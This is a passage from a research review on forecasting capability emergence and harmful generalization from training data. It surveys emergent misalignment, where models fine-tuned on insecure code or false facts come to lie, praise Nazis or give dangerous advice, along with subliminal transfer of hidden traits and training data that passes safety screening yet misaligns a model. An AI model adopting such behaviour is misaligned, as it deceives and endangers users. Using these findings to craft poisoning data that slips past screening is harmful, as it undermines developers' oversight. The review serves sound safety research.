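By this standard, only the Pile should produce strong induction heads. But induction heads did form on CC-100, the corpus Aoyama and colleagues used for their timing experiments, with a context of 64 tokens. The comparison is rough because the artificial passages contained repeats only in their second half, though doubling the real frequencies to allow for this would not change which corpora fall short.

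This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven. A name may be followed by the same word nearly every time, while "the" rarely is, and some passages repeat far more than others. In the artificial text, these rates were the same throughout. An average over a whole corpus can therefore hide the parts from which a model learns to copy.

Another of their experiments shows why entropy rate would be a poor substitute for these statistics. The researchers built six artificial sources in which each token affects the next. Before they added repetition, all six had entropy rates between 6.2 and 6.5 bits. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one produced induction heads. In that source, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, and the tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors. An m-local entropy with a short window would also miss much of the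 relevant structure, because the earlier occurrence can be far back.

### Earlier work on in-context learning

Research on such statistics goes back to Chan and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers to label images. Each prompt contained several labelled images and then a new one, which the model could label using the examples in the prompt or labels memorised in its weights. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, three properties favoured in-context learning: images of the same class came in bursts, images within a class varied widely, and the labels of classes changed between prompts. These properties also weakened the model's memory for labels. The model developed both abilities only when the distribution was long-tailed, with a few common classes and many rare ones.

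In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on examples of linear rules, which the models had to apply to new inputs. When training included few distinct rules, the models behaved as if no others existed. Above a threshold number of rules, they could also infer new ones from the prompt. In this case, a simple count of the rules in the training data clearly separates two kinds of generalization.

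Whether a model has in-context learning can also depend on how long it has trained. Barez and colleagues report that in settings like Chan and colleagues', a model can develop the ability and then rely on memorised labels instead, while the training loss is still falling. Even if a data measure correctly predicts that an ability will form, the finished model may therefore lack it.

### When the data also set the timing

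Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) show in *The emergence of sparse attention* that data can affect when induction heads form as well as whether they form, so the timing doesn't depend on training settings alone. They studied sparse attention, in which a head concentrates on a few relevant tokens. In their simplest task, a model receives $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ random numbers, and has to transform one of them into the right output.

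The model has to learn where to look and what to do with the token it finds. At first its attention is even, so the relevant token supplies only $1/T$ of the input to the rest of the network. The weights that transform the token therefore learn slowly. Meanwhile, the attention has no reason to favour the right token until those weights are useful. Let $w$ be the progress of the weights and $a$ the extra attention score of the right token. Near the start of training,

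$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other. The loss stays almost flat for a time roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$, then drops sharply. If the relevant token appears $r$ times in each sequence, this flat period is $r$ times shorter. Simulations matched this prediction almost exactly.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a task that requires an induction head. The model sees a list of token pairs and has to recall the partner of one token. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $K$ pairs in the list, the time until accuracy reached 5% was proportional to

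$$V^{0.79}K^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs therefore delays the ability by a factor of about 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary delays it by a factor of about 1.7. Repeating the relevant pair within each list sped up learning by up to four times, and asking about two particular tokens more often than the others sped it up by up to two times. With too much repetition, however, a model could learn to choose the most frequent partner in the list, which fails when no pair repeats.

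These power laws use properties of the data that researchers know before training. But the exponents depend on the optimiser, the architecture and the task, so researchers have to fit them to earlier runs before forecasting. Even the direction of an effect can change. Longer sequences delayed the ability in the recall task, while Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. They suggest that a longer piece of real text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, whereas a longer recall list mainly adds distractions.

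### Attention patterns learned at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in language models trained on real text. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The tasks included copying a string, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

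Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the copying task, but all ten with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. The successful models learned the task at widely different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size doesn't matter, but they measured something different, the attention of the best single head on random tokens. Baherwani and colleagues required the whole model to answer a particular prompt correctly, which can take several heads and other parts of the network.

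Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the checkpoint just before it, to find out what had changed. They inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that learning where to attend had been the main obstacle. The experiment doesn't forecast when an ability will appear, because the researchers could choose the heads only after it had appeared.

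Their experiments with artificial data are more relevant to complexity measures. In one task, each output was the parity of a fixed set of input cells. Transformers with 8 input cells could learn the task for sets of any size, but with 32 cells they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless the set contained one cell or all of them.

In another task, transformers learned cellular automata from a collection of 256 random rules. Wider rows led to longer periods without progress, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues then added a bias that directed attention towards the relevant cells, which shortened this period to about 100 steps at every width. Changing the number of rules, the number of possible cell values or the number of times a rule was applied per row mostly did not affect the period's length, although such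 changes can still make the full task harder to learn.

The delay before any progress therefore depended mainly on how hard the relevant cells were to find. A measure of how complicated the rules are would not have captured this, because widening the rows leaves the rules unchanged, and adding rules gives a model more to learn without necessarily delaying its first progress.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether pre-pretraining makes abilities appear sooner. They trained models with 160 million parameters first on crossing brackets or neural cellular automata, then on 10 billion tokens of web text. Both kinds of artificial data tended to make the models complete repeated words earlier, even counting the extra tokens, but neither consistently helped with numbered lists. One model trained on automata solved the task about two people, while the bracket-trained and ordinary models with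 the same seed had not solved it by the end of training.

The researchers used only four seeds, which they caution is too few when runs vary so much. They also set the initial weights with Pythia's standard recipe. Stern and colleagues found that better initial weights could remove much of the apparent benefit of pre-pretraining, so the same might be true here.

### Two outcomes from one dataset

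Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that, at each size, differed only in their seeds. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalizing well and others poorly. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose fairly gradually with model size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size could have seen a sudden jump when runs at neighboring sizes landed in different clusters.

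Changing the data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

| Share of multiple-choice questions | Results across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models near 0% accuracy |
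| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All models around 25% or above |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models near 0% had not even learned to answer in the right format. Training loss did not separate the models this way, so it would have been little help in predicting which ones would fail.

They also tested a case in which the training examples allow two rules. To turn "The dog that has barked is asleep" into a question, English moves the main verb "is" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which produces "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" The question examples fitted both rules, while other sentences contained structures that encouraged one or the other. When 10% of those other sentences encouraged the English rule, average accuracy rose abruptly from near zero to about 80%, but models trained with some random seeds still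 learned the simpler rule. Some did so even when all of those sentences encouraged the English rule.

Because the runs with these seeds all used the same data, a measure of the data could at most give a probability of success. Testing such a forecast takes many runs on each dataset, which is practical for small models but not for the largest ones.

### Forecasting individual runs

Howe's method can distinguish between seeds because it uses measurements taken from each model during training. In the main experiment, 30 two-layer transformers trained on the same artificial language with the same settings, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The induction head depends on another attention head, which marks each position with the preceding token. Howe tracked this second head in each run, and an alarm went off once its score passed 0.10.

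The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the models gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their data had no repetition or they had only one layer, and none of them triggered the alarm.

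Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it blind on new runs. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the capability would appear. The prediction was correct in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

Two further experiments exposed weaknesses in the alarm. In the original language, the current token was enough to predict the next one unless a sequence repeated. Howe designed another language in which the token before the current one also mattered, so the head that triggers the alarm was useful for more than induction. All ten models that could not learn induction in this language gave false alarms. Counting an alarm only when early signs of copying appeared at the same time eliminated these false alarms. The language's m-local entropy could probably have revealed the problem in advance, since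 it shows whether looking one token further back improves prediction.

The other weakness was the fixed warning time of 975 steps. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the interval about 2.3 times longer. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came after about 84% of the time to induction:

$$t_{\text{induction}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950, with a window from 5,550 to 6,800. In another blind test with a new learning rate, this version's window contained the induction step in all five runs. If the alarm also came 84% of the way to induction in the runs with half the batch size, induction took more than twice as many steps there. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives an increase of only 29%, so its constants may not apply to very different data or models.

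Induction heads appear at fairly similar times across seeds. Guessing step 6,525, the midpoint of Howe's 30 runs, would have been within 16% of the right time for every run. A good forecast from data and settings could be nearly as accurate. But some runs never acquire the harder abilities that Baherwani et al. and Zhao et al. studied, so an average time for those abilities would be misleading.

Howe's method also requires researchers to know which internal part of the model develops first. They know this for induction heads, but not for most of the capabilities that worry safety researchers. Howe tested only one capability in small models, and Barez and colleagues note that nearly all other evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back at finished runs.

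### Benchmark trends as a baseline

A simpler way to forecast the abilities of the most advanced models is to extend the trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can plot the best score against time and continue the line without access to the training data or the models' internals.

Such a trend describes overall progress, so it can rise smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. It does not show when an ability that no benchmark measures will appear. Extrapolating it also assumes that developers will keep improving their data and methods at about the same rate.

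Another baseline is the order in which abilities appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that tasks emerge in much the same order in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models from different families with different training data. A developer could use the order from an earlier model to judge whether a new one is ahead or behind. If the order hardly changes between ordinary text corpora, measuring the corpus would do little to improve a forecast of that order.

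Barez and colleagues describe a more targeted method by Snell and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would emerge without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method can forecast an ability only if someone has already thought of it and has examples to train on.

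A data measure would be useful alongside these methods only if it explained differences that they miss, such as why only one of two models with the same size and computing budget gains an ability. To test this fairly, researchers would first record the forecast from the benchmark trend, then add the data measure and check whether the errors on later models get smaller. This would be difficult outside the companies that train the largest models, since they rarely publish their datasets.

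Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment shows that data can cause such differences. With the model and method held fixed, the models mostly failed to answer in the right format when questions made up 5% of the data, but did so consistently when the share rose above 20%. A benchmark trend cannot represent that change. However, the share of relevant examples was already a useful predictor, and a complexity measure would have to predict better than that. None of these studies tested whether statistical complexity, excess entropy or epiplexity can.

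## Fine-tuning studies and the forecasting of dangerous generalization

In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, the training questions fit two rules, and a model that learned the wrong one only wrote bad English. Fine-tuning examples can also fit several rules, and generalization is dangerous when the model adopts one that makes it behave harmfully in other situations. To forecast this from the data, we would need a measure that predicts which rule a model will adopt.

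Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The training data didn't show whether to write like this only for maths or all the time. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters too.

### Emergent misalignment

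Betley and colleagues reported a much worse case in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and another language model judges many answers to each.

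Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Harmless examples can also produce it. Tan and colleagues found that models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels of wrongness, then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on each level. When the training answers were about maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

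These rates depend on details of the data and the test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the dataset. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect, but this reversal mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

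### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control dataset with the same insecure code, but in this dataset the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned.

The answers in the two datasets are identical, so any measure of the answers alone gives both datasets the same score. Only the requests differ, and they change what the answers imply about the assistant. In the original dataset, the assistant harms a user who trusts it, whereas in the control it does what a teacher asked. Betley and colleagues suggested that the control is harmless because we can explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions.

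Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. If the request makes insecure code unsurprising, the model already gives that code a higher probability, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. They tested this by adding a fixed instruction to every insecure code example. An instruction stating that the model's code often has subtle errors greatly reduced misalignment when the model was tested without it. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Repeating the same sentence in every example adds almost nothing to the entropy rate or any other measure of complexity, but the sentence's meaning determined how the model generalized.

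However, the control dataset was not completely safe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used questions worded like the training requests to retest models trained on this dataset. They also tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, instructing them to write the answer as a string of Python code.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
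|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

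GPT-4.1 still learned harmful behaviour from data containing the teaching requests, but the requests mostly confined that behaviour to prompts resembling them. GPT-4o learned almost none of it from the same data, and a measure of the data alone could not have predicted this difference between the models.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which people can't see anything wrong with the data. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a student model on the lists, and the student also came to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student started as the same model.

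Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why the starting model matters. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, and this shift slightly changes which numbers it writes. When a copy of the same model learns to imitate those numbers, its activations shift in nearly the same direction, which also represents love of the animal in that model. A different model represents animals and numbers differently, so imitating the same numbers needn't shift it towards loving the animal.

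The effect extends to skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student based on the same model by about 17 percentage points. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Preferences can also pass between models that don't share a starting model, but usually much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial weights and the order of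 their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Subliminal learning was strongest when the addition was of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did find it with full training in a small Pythia model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student chose wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it chose them in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same instruction as in training, but in only 13% when that instruction was missing.

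The same list of numbers can therefore pass on a strong preference, a weak one or none, depending on the student and how it is trained. A measure that gives the list a single score can't predict all of these results.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall number frequencies. Because the draws are independent, the new lists have zero excess entropy and zero statistical complexity, and a student can learn the preference from them only through how common each number is. Pythia students still picked up 40 to 92% of the original effect, but students in a second model family picked up only 5 to 36%.

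### Renaming every symbol

A simple argument shows that these failures are not specific to owls or insecure code. Suppose we rename the symbols of a source one-to-one, so that every symbol $x$ becomes $f(x)$ and no two symbols get the same new name. Each block of symbols then has the same probability as before under its new name:

$$P'(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_L)) = P(x_1,\dots,x_L)$$

The block entropy $H(L)$ depends only on the list of block probabilities, not on which block has which probability, so renaming doesn't change it for any $L$. The entropy rate, m-local entropy and excess entropy all come from the block entropies, so they don't change either. Two pasts that implied the same future still do after renaming, so the causal states occur as often as before and the statistical complexity is the same.

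Renaming the symbols doesn't change the Chomsky level, since a machine that recognises the old strings will recognise the new ones once we rename the symbols in its rules. Lempel-Ziv complexity also stays the same, because it depends only on whether runs of symbols match.

For epiplexity, the match is only approximate. A program for the renamed data can consist of the old program and a table of new names. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for an arbitrary renaming takes up to $\log_2(50{,}000!)$, or about 708,000 bits. Swapping just two words takes about 30 bits. Occasionally, this small added length could make a quite different program the best one and change the epiplexity by more, but none of this depends on whether the words are harmful.

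In a dataset of correctly answered safety questions, the answer is "yes" for drinking water and "no" for drinking bleach. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would make the dataset dangerous without changing its scores. Randomly renaming the whole vocabulary would turn it into gibberish with almost the same scores. These measures can't distinguish harmful content from harmless content because they don't depend on what the symbols mean.

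The argument doesn't rule out a useful correlation in a particular collection of data. Real harmful datasets aren't renamed versions of harmless ones, and they might, for example, be more repetitive. But such a correlation would come from how people wrote the data, so we couldn't rely on it for data from another source.

### Meaning in a pretrained model

An untrained network treats the original and renamed datasets alike. Its starting weights for each token are random and come from the same distribution, so on average it learns "yes" for bleach just as easily as "no". To a pretrained model, the two datasets are very different because the words already have meanings.

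Suppose a pretrained model gives the correct answer to each safety question a probability of 99% and the wrong answer 1%. Before fine-tuning, encoding a correct answer with the model's probabilities takes 0.0145 bits, and encoding a wrong one takes 6.64 bits. Over 6,000 questions, that comes to about 87 bits for the safe dataset and 39,900 bits for the dangerous one. The measures from the previous section assign the two datasets equal complexity, even though the safe dataset contains almost nothing new to this model and the dangerous one contradicts the model's predictions.

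A developer could in principle get this difference from data alone by measuring the fine-tuning set together with the pretraining text. Swapping "yes" and "no" in only one of them would make them contradict each other. In practice, the easiest way to include the pretraining text is to use a model trained on it.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran an experiment close to the imagined swap but didn't measure complexity. For each of 12 recent events, they wrote datasets that differed only in whether the stated outcome was true. Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers no more often than before fine-tuning, while the false versions caused misalignment to varying degrees. Changing one claim throughout a dataset hardly affects its structure, so the difference in results must mostly come from how the claim relates to what the model had already learned.

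Changing the model instead of the data also changes the result. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. They then used prompts based on these associations to limit what the model learned from later training. The prompts worked only if the model had already learned the associations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes first training a model to respond to a special prompt much as it normally would. When the model was then taught an undesirable behaviour under that prompt, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine settings tested.

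### Why the broad rule might be simpler

These results count against measures of the fine-tuning data alone, but complexity could still matter if we measure it relative to the model. Bad medical advice fits a narrow rule, "give harmful answers to medical questions", and a broad one, "give harmful answers". We can give each rule a cost in bits:

$$\text{cost} = L(\text{rule}\mid\text{model}) + \sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{example}_i\mid \text{rule},\text{model})}$$

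The first term is the length of the shortest description of the rule for someone who already has the model. The second is the length of the examples when encoded using the rule. If both rules fit the examples equally well, the second terms are equal, and the rule with the shorter description has the lower total no matter how many examples there are. The broad rule would have a short description if the model already represents harmful characters, which it could have learned from fiction and other text. The narrow rule needs an extra condition to confine the behaviour to medicine.

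Some evidence suggests that the broad rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly and found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and a narrow solution may exist that these schedules can't find.

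Other evidence suggests that the broad behaviour uses something the model already had before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations associated with its persona, the character it presents. After normal fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

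Counting bits also helps explain Dubiński and colleagues' results with mixed data, because harmless chat is evidence against the broad rule. Suppose the extra condition in the narrow rule takes 200 bits to state, and each harmless answer takes 2 more bits to encode under the broad rule. With more than 100 harmless answers, the narrow rule needs fewer bits in total. It still allows harmful behaviour near the original topic. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the road trip in a question about being bored was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

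In some settings, transformers follow the simpler of two rules that both fit their input. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences from two types of Markov chain. In one, the next symbol depended on the previous symbol, and in the other on the previous three. The second type can reproduce the first exactly, so a sequence of the first type fits both. Given such a sequence, the transformers predicted as if it came from the simpler type.

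An ideal Bayesian learner does the same. With $K$ unknown probabilities and $N$ symbols, learning the probabilities takes about $\tfrac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, the same expression as for logarithmic growth in predictive information. For three symbols, the simple chain has 6 unknown probabilities and the complex one has 54, so after 1,000 symbols they take about 30 and 269 bits. The complex chain can fit random variation in the sequence better, but this typically saves only about 35 bits, so the learner strongly favors the simple chain.

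Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both of two rules for strings of bits, copying the first bit and taking the majority of three others. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. But it inferred that rule from its prompt, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights, could work differently. The transformers had also trained on equal numbers of simple and complex chains, so they may have learned the preference from that mixture.

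Perhaps the most direct evidence for a model-relative measure comes from surprisal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two models on wrong trivia answers that ranged from typical to quite untypical of the model's own writing. The higher the model's surprisal on the training answers, the more misaligned it became on prompts that resembled the training instruction. Surprisal can measure how much a model has to change, but not whether the change is harmful. Maths answers in Spanish and capital letters, for example, are also surprising, but learning to write them does no harm.

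Misalignment also spreads less evenly than we would expect if the model had learned a single broad rule. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment becomes less common as questions become less similar to the training prompts. Putting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into programming tasks, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A theory based on description length would have to explain why the format matters so much. None of these studies calculated the lengths of the competing rules before training, so we don't yet know whether the theory can be used to make forecasts.

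### Predictors that use the model

Researchers have tried several predictors based on a model's probabilities or activations. The table compares some of them.

| What researchers measured | When they measured it | What they predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's disbelief in the training answers (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning | Misalignment at each level of wrongness | Correlation above 0.8 in all four subjects |
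| Remaining belief in the true fact (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues) | After fine-tuning | Misalignment caused by each false fact | Correlation of 0.96, leaving out one exception |
| Distance of a question from the training prompts (Li and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning | Which questions get harmful answers | Average rank correlation of −0.73 |
| Activations on the test question (Zhang and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning | Which questions get harmful answers | 20 to 50% of the variation |
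| Effect of adding the teacher's shift to the original model (Blank and colleagues) | Before training the student | Which of 16 animal preferences pass to the student | Rank correlation of 0.75 |

The first result is promising because the researchers can measure disbelief before fine-tuning. But each subject had only five levels of wrongness, and with five points, a correlation of 0.8 or stronger would occur by chance about one time in ten. The correlation of 0.96 is much stronger evidence of a link between belief and misalignment, but it isn't a forecast because it describes models that had already been fine-tuned.

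Li and colleagues' measure can show where a behaviour will spread, but not whether the behaviour is harmful. They calculated the distances using only the training prompts, not the answers, so good and bad medical advice on the same questions would give the same distances. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest, and predicting the answer to a single question would be harder.

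Zhang and colleagues had to fit their formula to the scores of models that were already fine-tuned, so forecasting with it would require earlier runs on similar data. Blank and colleagues' method requires knowing which preference the teacher might pass on, so a developer who has only the lists of numbers wouldn't know which animal to test.

Persona vectors come closer to a general test of a dataset. Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations under instructions to be evil and to be kind, and took the difference between the averages. This gives a direction $v$ for evil, and the same method works for other traits. To score a dataset, they proposed measuring how far its examples move the original model's activations $a_i$ in that direction:

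$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along such a direction and how strongly it later expressed the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether the dataset scores could also predict misalignment. Within each subject, the scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (scheming for personal gain) rose as the answers became more wrong, so persona vectors detected false content before training.

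Persona scores failed a harder test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two versions of the training data for each of 12 false facts. For the first, they told a model to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two versions had similar persona scores. A safety classifier and a language model judge flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, though they caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

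Some of the disagreement is about whether personas are the right explanation. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned. However, models trained on different kinds of advice had very similar directions. A predictor developed on one format, such as code, may therefore fail on another, such as advice.

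*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a simple formula could often predict how frequently a model shows a trait on other topics from how frequently it shows that trait on its training topic. The training-topic rate can only be measured after fine-tuning, so the formula can replace some testing but can't help choose a dataset in advance. The formula also depends on the training method, because changing only the earlier layers made unsafe behaviour spread more than changing only the later ones.

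*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is the most direct attempt at forecasting, and covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 types of failure. For each combination, a forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that type of failure. The forecaster does well above chance without running or training the model. It is given the model's identity and the type of failure as well as the data, so it can use information that complexity measures leave out.

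A forecast of this kind also has to specify the test. A prediction of no misalignment for GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code would look almost entirely correct on ordinary questions, but the same model gives misaligned answers 22% of the time when the prompt asks for a Python string.
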